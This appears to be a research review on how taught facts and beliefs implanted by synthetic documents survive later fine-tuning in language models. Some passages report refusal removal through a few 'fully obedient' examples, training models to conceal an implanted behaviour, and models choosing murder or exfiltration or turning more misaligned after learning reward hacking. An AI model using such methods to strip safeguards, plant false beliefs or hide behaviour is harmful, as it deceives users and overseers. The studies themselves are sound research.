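Without a penalty, the models mostly lost the tendency to give full answers. Their typical response to one set of instructions shrank from 190 words to 20, while their MMLU multiple-choice scores hardly changed. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting in their Verilog experiment only with multiple-choice benchmarks, so they may have missed this kind of damage. Shi and colleagues found little difference between matching the full probabilities and training on the model's sampled answers. Training on answers from another source to the same instructions increased forgetting from 3.1 points to 7.5.

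In both studies, the model was at risk of losing its general ability. Protecting taught facts requires replay text that mentions them. A model generating text freely will rarely mention Maren Oldquist's birthplace, so it makes sense to prompt the copy with questions about the taught subjects.

Wang and colleagues automate something similar. They take influential snippets from the new data and have the old model continue them, so the replay covers old knowledge that shares words with the new. This reduced forgetting in their experiments. The method also fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that new facts do the most damage to old facts about similar names.

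### Choosing a mixture

A developer who controls both stages should keep the full list of taught facts and replay from all of it in rotation, since a short list takes up almost no storage. For later training on chat, code or mathematics, replaying 5% is a sensible start. At that share, Llama kept at least 88.9% of its PopQA and TriviaQA answers after all five of those datasets. If the later data teach new facts, adding two passages of general text per example is also worthwhile. Random words in the first stage are mainly useful for arbitrary strings such as serial numbers.

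For a developer who controls only the first stage, the choice between random words and general text depends on what the next developer is likely to do. Random words improved all six averages in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. For PopQA and TriviaQA, general text did about 10 points better than random words if the later data contained no new facts, but 36 to 42 points worse if it did. On those figures, general text is the better choice for these two datasets only if the chance of later training on new facts is below about one in five. For codes, random words were better either way. The experiments deliberately overfitted the models to the later data, so a milder later stage could change which option is better.

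Someone who controls only the later training stage can still replay the facts if the original developer supplies them. Otherwise, the best substitute is to save a copy of the model before training, collect realistic questions about the subjects that matter, and replay the copy's answers. Replaying the answers also preserves any mistakes in them, so they need checking first. LoRA and a low learning rate add protection and don't require knowing the facts.

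The amount of replay can change during training. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adjusts the amount of old text in each batch based on how far the loss on old text has risen above its level in the original model. The same rule could work for taught facts. The developer would record the loss on each fact before the later training stage, check it at intervals, and replay the facts whose loss has risen most.

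## Telling a hidden fact from an erased one

A model that answers wrongly after later training may have lost the fact from its weights, or it may still hold the fact while something else stops it from giving the answer. Unlike an erased fact, which has to be taught again, a hidden fact can come back with a different prompt, with a little training on other facts, or even with more of the training that hid it.

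### Stored memory and accessible memory

Psychologists made this distinction for people long before anyone applied it to language models. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested 929 high-school students on lists of words. The students heard each word after the name of its category, such as "bomb" after "weapons". When they wrote down what they remembered, only half of them could see the category names. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, seeing the names raised average recall from about 16 words to about 36. Both groups had learned the list in the same way, so the students without the names must have stored many words that they could not retrieve.

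A category name can also help someone guess, so Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how many correct answers guessing could explain. On one 24-word list, students given the category names wrote down an average of 3.1 more words, right or wrong, than the others. Guessing alone would have made about 0.16 of those extra words correct, but the students got 1.7 more words right. Tests for hidden facts in a language model need a similar check, because a prompt that helps the model retrieve a fact may also help it guess.

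In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) found that a different prompt can restore capabilities a language model seemed to have lost. Models also fail to retrieve facts that no later training has disturbed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first.

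Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a model had to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but all four tests to count as knowing it. Even so, when models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly.

### Retraining on half the people and testing the other half

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, showed that a model can fail most questions about facts it still stores, which they call spurious forgetting. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about people from that group, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. In the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

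They then took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those from the end of the stage scored 96%. Learning one person's birthday doesn't reveal another's, so the model must have kept most of the facts throughout.

The falling curve shows the average probability of the answer's first token, while the recovered scores count complete, exact answers. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because even by exact match the model answered only 11% of the old questions at the end.

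Another of their experiments is weaker evidence. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every harmful request in a test, but it refused none after training on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. But refusing is a single habit, and a model might learn it from ten examples even if none of the original training had survived.

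Zheng and colleagues formally define forgetting as spurious if further training on data without the old facts returns the loss on those facts to its original level. Few real cases would meet this strict definition, and even the biography model had fallen to 96%. Reporting the share of facts recovered is more useful.

These facts came from pretraining on written biographies, and the question stage mainly taught the model how to answer. A fact taught only through a prompt and answer has no such separate source, so later training might erase it more easily, though the experiment doesn't test this.

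### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Old facts can also come back without retraining on old questions. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* split the possible answers to each kind of question into two lists. For birthplaces, for example, each list would hold half of the towns. The researchers pretrained a small model on 2,000 invented people whose answers all came from list 1 and 2,000 whose answers all came from list 2. They then trained it on 500 new people with answers from list 2 only.

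Recall of the old list-1 facts collapsed before the model had learned most of the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined. In a version with feed-forward layers, like those in ordinary language models, recall fell to 53% by step 30, climbed back to 93% and later declined to 75%. During the collapse, recall of the old list-2 facts barely fell. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

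At its lowest point, a version of the model with only attention layers answered just 12% of the list-1 questions correctly. But for 86% of the list-1 questions, it still ranked the correct answer above every other answer in list 1. Its errors came mostly from ranking list-2 answers above the correct one.

The timing of the low point depended on how many of the new facts the model had learned. The low point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but the model always had between 36% and 44% of the new facts right by then. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, so some of the extra forgetting they cause may be temporary.

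### How a shared shift hides the old facts

The researchers explain the three phases with an associative memory, which links keys to answers much like the simplified model that Kaplan and colleagues used for similar names. Here each key represents a whole question, such as Oldquist's birthplace, and has a part common to all questions and a part of its own:

key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × own part

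The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. A first layer of weights turns the key into an internal state, a normalisation step rescales that state to a fixed length, and a second layer turns the rescaled state into probabilities for the answers.

Suppose Tarvik is in list 1 and the model is now learning people born in list-2 towns. The overlap between any two keys is roughly α, since their own parts are nearly unrelated, so each training step moves the states for all the old questions alike:

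change in state ≈ −η × α × (average gradient for the new facts)

where η is the learning rate and the gradient is taken with respect to the state. At the start, the model spreads its guesses about the new people over both lists, so every correction moves probability towards list 2. These corrections add up, and all the old states move together. The model now favours list-2 towns for Oldquist too. If the new answers come from both lists, the corrections largely cancel.

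Normalisation makes the collapse worse and later reverses it. Because the total length of the state is fixed, a larger common shift leaves less room for the part that belongs to Oldquist alone. If *s* is the size of the common shift, the researchers derive

rate of change of *s* = α√*d* × σ(σ*u* − *sv*) / (*s*² + σ²)^1.5

Here *d* is the number of entries in the state and σ is the size of each fact's own part. The value *u* measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and *v* measures the same for the new facts' own parts.

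At first *v* is negative because the model confidently gives wrong answers about the new people. Shrinking the new people's own parts therefore helps, and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts, *v* is positive. The shift now hides correct answers, so training reduces it for both old and new questions.

The table uses an invented example in which σ and α√*d* are both 1. Oldquist's own part of the state gives Tarvik a lead of 4 in log probability over every other town, and the shared direction gives list-2 towns a lead of 4. Normalisation reduces both leads according to how much of the state each part takes up.

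| Stage | *s* | *u* | *v* | Rate of change of *s* | Tarvik's lead in list 1 | Tarvik's lead over list 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | +0.50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| New answers from the right list, mostly wrong | 1 | 0 | −1 | +0.35 | 2.8 | 0 |
| New facts mostly learned | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.18 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| New facts almost fully learned | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

In the third row, the model gives a list-2 town for Oldquist, although Tarvik is still the leading town in list 1. By the last row, the model answers Tarvik again. The shift has almost stopped shrinking by then, because the force that reverses it weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear. This is one reason recovery is incomplete.

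The erosion instead comes from slight, chance overlaps between the parts of the keys specific to each fact. Because of these overlaps, each new fact also pushes Oldquist's state in a different direction, and nothing in the training reverses these small changes. When the associative memory got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer of a randomly chosen new fact.

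Removing any of the three ingredients changed the outcome in simulations. When the keys had less in common, the collapse slowed until only gradual forgetting remained. Forgetting was also gradual when the new answers came from both lists. Without normalisation, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered. The researchers also removed the part of the weight change that acts on what the keys share. When recall of the old facts was at its lowest, this raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall only from 55% to 91%, because erosion had begun.

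The mechanism doesn't explain every early collapse. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the new people's cities, universities and employers came from the same lists as the old people's. Under this mechanism, that overlap should have made forgetting slow, but recall collapsed within 150 steps. Another cause may be the misplaced confidence about unfamiliar people that Zucchet and colleagues describe.

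### The test in OLMo 2

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* tests a pretrained language model, OLMo 2 1B. The old facts were 422 facts the model had learned in pretraining, such as who makes a product or where a company has its headquarters. The model answered 87% of them correctly before the later training. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old answer.

In one run, the researchers taught the model about invented people, who were randomly assigned real employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. In another, they taught it the manufacturers of real products. Recall of the old facts fell in both runs but recovered only in the run with invented people. The shared direction soon stops helping with invented people, because their names give no clue to the answers. It remains useful for products, whose names hint at what kind of company makes them, so training does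 not reverse the shift.

The researchers then tried to undo the shift by editing the weights. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The strongest pattern is called the top singular direction. The researchers removed it from the change in each of 112 matrices, which took out about 15% of a typical change, measured by squared size.

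| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The edit restored most of the lost facts in both runs, even though further training on the products never did. At step 400, it recovered about two thirds of the loss in the run with invented people and three quarters in the run with products. Removing a random pattern of the same size did not change recall of the old facts.

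The edit also removed much of what the model had just learned, but it seems to have done more than return the model to an earlier point in training. At 34% accuracy on the new product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts. The unedited model had recalled only 73% of them when it reached the same accuracy on the new facts.

These results all come from one pretrained model with a billion weights, and the products and invented people differ in more ways than what their names reveal. The model learned the old facts in pretraining, where it had probably seen many of them repeatedly in varied text. Nobody has shown that the same edit restores facts taught by fine-tuning. Ordinary later training, such as on chat or code, may not concentrate answers as these new facts did, so the collapse might look different there.

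### Changing the prompt and ranking the answers

A developer whose model has stopped giving taught facts can use these experiments to find out whether the facts are hidden or erased. The tests work best with several hundred facts, a checkpoint saved just before the later stage, and a control model that was never taught the facts. Changing the prompt takes the least effort, so it makes sense to try that first.

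The most helpful prompt is usually the text that taught the fact, up to the point where the answer appears. If the model gives Tarvik there but not in reply to an ordinary question, the fact is hidden. Other wordings, a few worked examples in the prompt and letting the model reason first are also worth trying. The main danger is that the extra context reveals the answer, for example by mentioning a river that runs through Tarvik. The control model should get the same prompts, and the same number of them, because more tries make a lucky guess more likely. Random guessing among 200 towns has a 0.5% chance of being right on a single try, but almost a 10% chance of being right at least once in 20 tries.

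If no prompt works, the next step is to rank the correct answer against other answers of the same type, because a shift common to all the taught towns can push them below other words without changing their order. Before the later training, OLMo got 54 of the 422 old facts wrong. In 47 of those cases, the right answer ranked first among the possible answers, but a continuation that was not an answer ranked above it.

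Suppose Tarvik ranks third among 200 towns in the taught model and 120th in the control. If similar differences appear across many facts, they are strong evidence that the weights still link the subjects to their answers. A high rank without the control is weak evidence, because a place like London ranks high for almost anyone. A low rank doesn't prove that the fact was erased, since later training may have pushed some towns down the ranking more than others.

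A developer can also supply the beginning of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to questions they had got wrong. For answers of two or more tokens, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. It corrected about two thirds of errors when the model had ranked the correct token second to fifth, and fewer than a third when the model had ranked that token below the top thousand.

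But the first token can itself hint at the answer. A model that has never learned where the 1900 Olympics took place may still guess Paris from a "P". Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct beginning with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. They used each beginning as the correct one for one question and the wrong one for another. Four models continued the correct beginning more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence of stored knowledge on average, but it is too weak to show whether a particular fact is hidden or erased.

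Invented names have the same problem. If Tarvik is the only town the model has seen that starts with "Tar", it may complete the name no matter whom the question is about. Giving "Tar" in questions about other people would reveal this.

### Relearning without teaching the answers

Brief retraining can show that facts survive even when no prompt brings them out, if the model is tested on facts left out of the retraining. Suppose a model learned 400 birthplaces and can now give only 12% of them correctly. After a few steps of training on 40 of them, it gives 65% of the other 360 correctly. A control model that never learned the birthplaces gives 9% after the same retraining. Most of the recovery must therefore come from facts that were still in the first model's weights.

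Testing the 40 retrained facts would not show whether they had been hidden or erased, because the training taught them again. If the two groups share answers, the same error can occur less visibly, because the training can make the model guess a shared answer such as "Tarvik" more often. The control should show how large this effect is.

Some researchers measure how quickly a model relearns the old facts themselves, as Hetherington did with small networks. Faster relearning can mean that a trace of the facts survived, or that the model has become better at learning facts of that kind, as happened when Speicher and colleagues trained models on random strings. A fairer control would be a model first trained on a different set of birthplaces in the same format.

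A retraining test that recovers the facts is stronger evidence that they survived than a failed test is that they were erased. The retraining may itself overwrite facts, so the learning rate should be low and the developer should test after every few steps. Retraining may also repair only the damage the facts share. In the associative memory, replaying 16 of 128 old facts raised recall of the rest from 17% to 50% when recall was at its lowest, but only from 54% to 62% at the end, when most of the damage was specific to each fact.

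### Probing the activations

A probe is a small, separate model trained to read the answer from a language model's internal activations. For *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) trained a new output layer for each of BERT's 12 layers. When they asked where Rocky Balboa was born, layer 10 gave Philadelphia, but the last layer ranked it only 26th. Fine-tuning made such differences more common. An earlier layer did better than the last one on 7% of the kinds of fact they tested in the original model, and on 43% in a version fine-tuned to find answers in a passage.

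Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, got a similar result for skills. They trained Llama 2 7B on randomly chosen answers until it failed at certain tasks, but linear probes could still recover the correct answers from its activations. This training targeted the skills directly, so the experiment is weak evidence about facts that fade during unrelated training.

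A probe can mislead by learning the facts itself. Wallat and colleagues trained their added output layers, which had about 24 million weights each, on Wikipedia text. For taught birthplaces, the developer should train the probe on some people, test it on others, and repeat this on the control model. This needs many people for each town, so it can't be done for twenty isolated facts. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the answer, although the model may be unable to use it. If the probe fails, the answer may still be there in a form that the probe is too simple to read.

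### Editing the weight change

The last test repeats the OLMo edit. The developer subtracts the checkpoint saved before the later stage from the current weights, removes the top singular direction of the difference in each matrix, and tests the facts again. As a control, the developer removes a random pattern of the same size from a second copy of the model. If the first edit brings back hundreds of unrelated facts and the second doesn't, a shared shift was probably hiding them.

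This test needs more care than the others because it uses the old checkpoint. Removing the whole difference between the two checkpoints would restore every fact, including those that the later training had erased. Removing one pattern per matrix could also restore a single erased fact, if that pattern had overwritten it. It is very unlikely to restore hundreds of separate erased facts, so the number of facts restored matters. The developer should also compare the edited model with an earlier checkpoint that does equally well on the new task, to rule out the possibility that the edit simply undid some of the later training.

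The facts may be hidden rather than erased even when the edit fails. In the small attention-only model, the edit's effect aligned well with the common shift when recall was lowest (cosine 0.75), but the cosine had dropped to 0.22 by step 1,200. The edit is therefore more likely to work on checkpoints from early in the later stage.

A single failed test doesn't prove that a fact is gone. The best evidence of erasure is that the model taught the fact does no better than the control on any of the tests. At that point, teaching the fact again usually takes less effort than continuing to look for it.

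## Forecasting the life of an implanted belief

No one seems to have published a forgetting curve for a single false claim implanted through synthetic documents. Forecasts of how long such a belief will last therefore have to combine results on simpler facts with a few experiments in which researchers trained a model on documents and then trained it further. Most of those experiments measured behaviour rather than a factual belief. They suggest that the effect of the documents can outlast a lot of unrelated training, but that a small amount of contradictory data can override it.

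### The recipe in detail

For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), Slocum and colleagues describe a world in which the claim is true, including evidence, reasons and consequences. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, and then critiques and revises its drafts. This produces about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens for one claim, and costs about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

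Every synthetic document starts with a short tag. The loss excludes the tag, so the model learns to bring up the claim after seeing the tag but not to write the tag. Without the tag and the equal share of web text, the trained models sometimes mentioned the implanted subject in largely unrelated conversations. The base for this training is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has already had chat training, and the LoRA matrices have rank 64.

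Slocum and colleagues also varied the number, variety, consistency and realism of the documents. Models usually began to favour a false claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and adding more helped most with the least plausible claims. Variety had little effect on answers to direct questions but a large effect on whether a model applied the claim in related tasks. Agreement with the original description mattered much more than realism. For plausible claims, repeating 2,000 documents worked about as well as writing 40,000. For one implausible claim, about comments in computer code, repetition cut the share of answers that agreed with the claim from 80% to 50%.

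An implanted belief therefore differs in several ways from the factoids that Chen and colleagues used in their experiments on later training:

| | Factoid | Implanted belief |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | A short prompt and answer | About 40,000 documents |
| Wording | The same each time | Many types of document |
| Supporting context | None | Evidence, reasons and consequences |
| Earlier knowledge | The model could not answer | The model usually knew a different answer |
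| Weights trained | All of them | Added LoRA matrices |
| Test | Exact match | A judge decides which version an answer fits |

When an implanted belief conflicts with earlier knowledge, a model that forgets the belief can return to its earlier answer. It can go back to baking cakes at 350 °F instead of 450 °F, but it has no earlier answer for Maren Oldquist's birthplace. The model seems to retain the true answer after the false one is implanted. When Slocum and colleagues implanted the cake belief in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, it acknowledged in one example that 350 °F was the common advice and then chose 450 °F.

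### How deep the beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways: whether the model applies the claim in related contexts, whether it defends the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. They tested 24 false claims of varying plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended. Others gave false outcomes for recent events or contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

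The researchers tested whether the models applied a claim by setting tasks such as writing the software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether the models defended it by asking them to find errors in a text that agreed with the claim, or by having another model argue against it for four turns. The models held on to most of the claims, but their belief in the least plausible ones was inconsistent. A model could use the inverse cube law to solve physics problems and then identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage. Longer reasoning made little difference, and Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

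The internal test used 20 false and 20 true claims implanted in Llama 3.1 8B, and probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed all the ones about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

SDF doesn't always have such broad effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on direct questions, but not its behaviour in practical tasks or its answers to loosely related questions. These subjects are contested, so the result may not carry over to a fact like an oven temperature, but it is a reason to test implanted beliefs in practical tasks as well as with direct questions.

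In their open-ended test, Slocum and colleagues discard answers that don't clearly fit either version, so the score can understate how much a belief weakens during later training. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers favour 450 °F after the first stage, 5 favour 350 °F and 5 are vague, and that after later training the numbers are 50, 10 and 40. Belief falls from 90% to 50% if the vague answers are counted, but only from 95% to 83% if they are discarded.

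### Persistence and depth

Sun and colleagues found that models remembered passages contradicting common knowledge longest, while Slocum and colleagues found that such claims held up worst under challenge. Both can be right because a belief's persistence is different from its depth. Persistence is how much of the belief survives when further training changes the weights, while depth is how widely the model applies the belief, and how well it defends it, with the weights unchanged. Sun and colleagues' keyword test measures only recall, so a model can pass it without believing the passage.

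Later training can't delete a claim written into a model's system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, but models that Slocum and colleagues prompted this way often gave up the claim in debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen such beliefs by training a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with the relevant facts in the prompt. The beliefs became stronger but were still less resistant to push-back than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

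Slocum and colleagues found that a web search result contradicting an implanted belief greatly weakened it within a conversation. Because the weights had not changed, the belief should return in the next conversation.

Depth can still affect how soon a fading belief disappears from a model's answers. Take the log odds of the false answer against the true one, ln(probability of 450 °F / probability of 350 °F), which is zero when the model is undecided. Suppose that the documents move a fairly plausible claim from −3 to +3 and an implausible one from −6 to +1. If a share *r* of the gain survives later training, then

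log odds at the end = log odds before + *r* × gain

With these invented starting values, the probability of the false answer is:

| Share of gain kept | Fairly plausible claim | Implausible claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 73% |
| 90% | 92% | 57% |
| 75% | 82% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 8% |

The model favours the fairly plausible claim until half the gain is lost, but it stops favouring the implausible one after losing only 14%. Even if implausible claims persist better, as the results of Sun and colleagues suggest, the model may stop giving them as answers sooner.

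### Predictions from simpler facts

The percentages in these predictions are judgements of how likely each one is to hold, rather than measurements.

The log odds of an implanted claim will probably fall fastest at the start of later training, then more slowly (85%). Most forgetting curves for simpler facts have this shape. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to expect it. The paper reports that SDF shifts a model's activations towards the implanted subject even when the model reads unrelated text. Undoing the shift in small models raised the loss on the synthetic documents and, in two of three models, lowered the loss on web text. Later training on ordinary text should therefore tend to remove the shift, along with any part of the belief that depends on it. Judged answers may not show the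 early drop in log odds, because they change little until the log odds approach zero.

An implanted belief should outlast a factoid taught with one short prompt if both go through the same later training (75%). The main reason is that the model sees the belief more often, and Jagielski and colleagues found that models took longer to forget examples they had seen more often. Supporting details may also help, since a model that remembers a dark crust and a short baking time could work out that the oven must be hot. Variety by itself is a weaker reason, because O'Neill and colleagues found that facts taught with varied examples lasted no longer than facts taught by repetition.

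Later training on datasets full of new facts will probably harm an implanted belief more than training on chat or code with the same learning rate and number of steps (70%). The experiments of Chen and colleagues support this on average, although individual datasets varied widely. Kaplan and colleagues' work on similar names suggests that new facts about food and ovens would damage the cake belief more than new facts about football.

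It is hard to be sure, however, that later data are unrelated to a false belief. Ordinary web text, for example, includes recipes that use 350 °F, which would contradict a false belief about oven temperature. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, mixing general text into the later stage protected true facts while the model learned new ones, but it could weaken a false belief unless someone filters out the contradictions. Contradictions may have this effect even if their sources are unreliable. When Slocum and colleagues changed how credible the people and institutions in their documents appeared, the models learned the claims equally well.

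The effect of web text in the first stage is much harder to predict. Chen and colleagues found that it improved retention when the later training was on chat, code or mathematics, but reduced retention when the later training was on new facts. The standard SDF recipe is half web text, so the beliefs it implants might show the same pattern. There is perhaps a 60% chance that web text helps a belief survive training on chat and code, and about an even chance that it makes a belief less likely to survive training on new facts, because nobody has explained why the effect reversed in Chen and colleagues' results. Web text can also weaken the belief from the start. Minder and colleagues found a clear loss in Llama 3.2 1B and smaller losses in two other small models, while Slocum and colleagues found little effect on belief depth in the 70-billion-weight model.

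If an implanted belief disappears from a model's answers early in later training, a suitable prompt or brief retraining will probably recover a measurable part of it (65%). The belief is much less likely to return on its own during further unrelated training (20%). Where facts did return on their own, training on a narrow set of new answers had shifted many of the model's answers in the same way, which hid the facts. Ordinary chat data are not limited to such a narrow set.

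The tag from the synthetic documents is an obvious prompt to try, since the model learned to bring up the claim after it. Retraining is harder to interpret for a single belief, because a model retrained on the dark crust may infer the oven temperature from it rather than remember it, so that test needs several unrelated beliefs.

### Models trained further after learning from documents

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) provides the closest direct test. It used two versions of Qwen3-32B, released by Li and colleagues, that had learned a philosophy of impermanence intended to make a model less inclined to act in its own interest. One had learned it from example responses alone, and the other from synthetic documents followed by example responses. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on general instructions with answers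 written by Qwen3-32B itself, and measured how often the models chose murder or exfiltration in simulated scenarios.

The good behaviour wore off in both models, but less in the one that had trained on documents. At its worst point, that model had lost 39% of the original improvement, while the other had lost 88%. There was only one run of each, and the model trained on documents also had more training on the philosophy. It is unclear from the experiment whether either model forgot the philosophy or stopped acting on it.

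In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a charter that assigns crews to trading voyages without considering cost, and trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of text about it. They then trained the model on 100 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, followed by 8,192 examples of assigning crews in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, so the documents still had a strong influence after a long period of unrelated training.

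Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew lowered the figure to 13%. Yet the model could still recall the charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew. Testing a belief only by questioning the model about it would miss this change in its choices.

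The researchers did not test the model immediately before the instruction tuning, so their experiment doesn't measure retention. They also trained all the weights and used more than nine times as much text as Slocum and colleagues use for a claim.

In a second setting, Baines and colleagues taught models eight rules of an imaginary programming language called Python 4. Further training on examples that used only four of the rules made the models worse at applying the other four, at every model size. This later training was related to the missing rules, because code in the same language that never uses a rule may teach the model that the rule is optional. Developers who leave an implanted belief out of later data on the same subject therefore risk weakening it.

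A belief can score well on tests of depth and still fail to shape what a model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that portrayed reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The model expressed this belief in many kinds of tests, including debates. The researchers hoped the belief would stop the model from becoming misaligned more broadly when reinforcement learning taught it to reward hack. Instead, models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, while models that had not seen them scored 0.25 to 0.36.

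Documents worked much better when they created a new association. Jose and Stastny trained the same model on text that linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. After learning to reward hack, the model gave consequentialist reasons more often, while a model trained without the documents did not. They conclude that SDF can add associations that persist through later training but has trouble overriding existing ones. The reinforcement learning lasted only 24 steps and was on the same subject as the documents, so these experiments provide little evidence about gradual forgetting. They do suggest that filling a gap in a model's knowledge is a safer choice than replacing something it already knows.

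Results for longer reinforcement learning are mixed. In a study by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, cited by Baines and colleagues, the effects of alignment documents tended to disappear when the models were later trained to reason. In Kutasov and colleagues' study of a small Claude model, the benefits lasted, but the later training rewarded similar behaviour.

A different kind of evidence comes from combining weight changes that never interacted during training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, train a model on synthetic documents before it has had any chat training. They then add the resulting weight change to the finished version of the same model, a method they call grafting:

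final weights = pretrained weights + change from the documents + change from post-training

Post-training here means everything that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. The grafted models were made by adding the weight change from post-training to a pretrained model that had learned false claims. On five such claims in Qwen3-14B, they scored 82 out of 100 for belief, compared with 93 for finished chat models trained directly on the documents. Most of the belief therefore survives a large, mostly unrelated weight change. But that change came from a model without the belief, so no training step could respond to the belief. The experiment tests only accidental interference, and a real later training stage could weaken the belief more.

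Nutter and colleagues also trained some grafted models in a second stage to conceal an implanted behaviour. Before this stage, grafted Llama models scored 32 points lower than directly trained models, on a 100-point scale, for expressing the behaviour. Afterwards the gap was 2 points. The second stage included some examples of the behaviour, so the gap shrank through replay rather than recovery during unrelated training.

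Grafting may also remedy forgetting. With OLMo 3, a document update learned before post-training worked at every later stage. A developer could save the update and add it again if the belief fades. Nobody seems to have tried this on a model that still partly holds the belief, and adding the full update a second time might make the belief too prominent.

### A forecast for the cake belief

Suppose a developer uses the standard recipe to teach Llama 3.3 70B that cakes should bake at 450 °F, then merges the LoRA matrices into the main weights. For the later stage, the developer takes 20,000 conversations that don't mention baking or ovens from UltraChat, the chat dataset that Chen and colleagues used. The developer trains new LoRA matrices of rank 64 on these conversations for one pass, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, which takes 1,250 steps.

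The line that Chang and colleagues fitted to forgetting in pretraining gives little guidance here. It predicts that 33% of the gain will remain if forgetting depends on the number of training steps, but 93% if it depends on the number of tokens, assuming about 1,000 tokens per conversation. The estimates differ so much because each pretraining step covered more than four million tokens.

Two other results narrow the range. The document-trained model of de la Fuente and Conmy still had 61% of its improvement at its worst point. The Llama model of Chen and colleagues kept between 49% and 68% of its facts after training on UltraChat, but that training used a learning rate high enough to cause severe forgetting and continued until the model overfitted the conversations. A single pass at a low learning rate should cause less forgetting, so 80% retention is a reasonable central estimate.

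The table also covers two variations with the same number of examples. One replaces the conversations with questions and answers about invented people. The other keeps the conversations but replaces 400 of them, or 2%, with recipes for cakes baked at 350 °F. The ranges should contain the true value about four times in five. To convert the share of the gain into answers, the forecast assumes that the documents move the log odds from −3 to +3, as in the earlier example. The developer should replace these log odds with measured values before starting the later stage.

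| Later data | Share of gain kept | Probability of answering 450 °F |
|---|---|---|
| Chat without baking | 80% (50% to 95%) | 86% (50% to 94%) |
| New facts about invented people | 60% (25% to 85%) | 65% (18% to 89%) |
| Chat with 2% real recipes | 30% (0% to 60%) | 23% (5% to 65%) |

The estimate for real recipes relies mainly on the charter experiment, in which a similar share of conflicting examples reversed the model's choices. That experiment concerned a motive rather than a fact, and the conflicting examples were part of the training that taught the task. An isolated recipe might have less effect on a belief that 40,000 documents support.

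### The experiment that would check it

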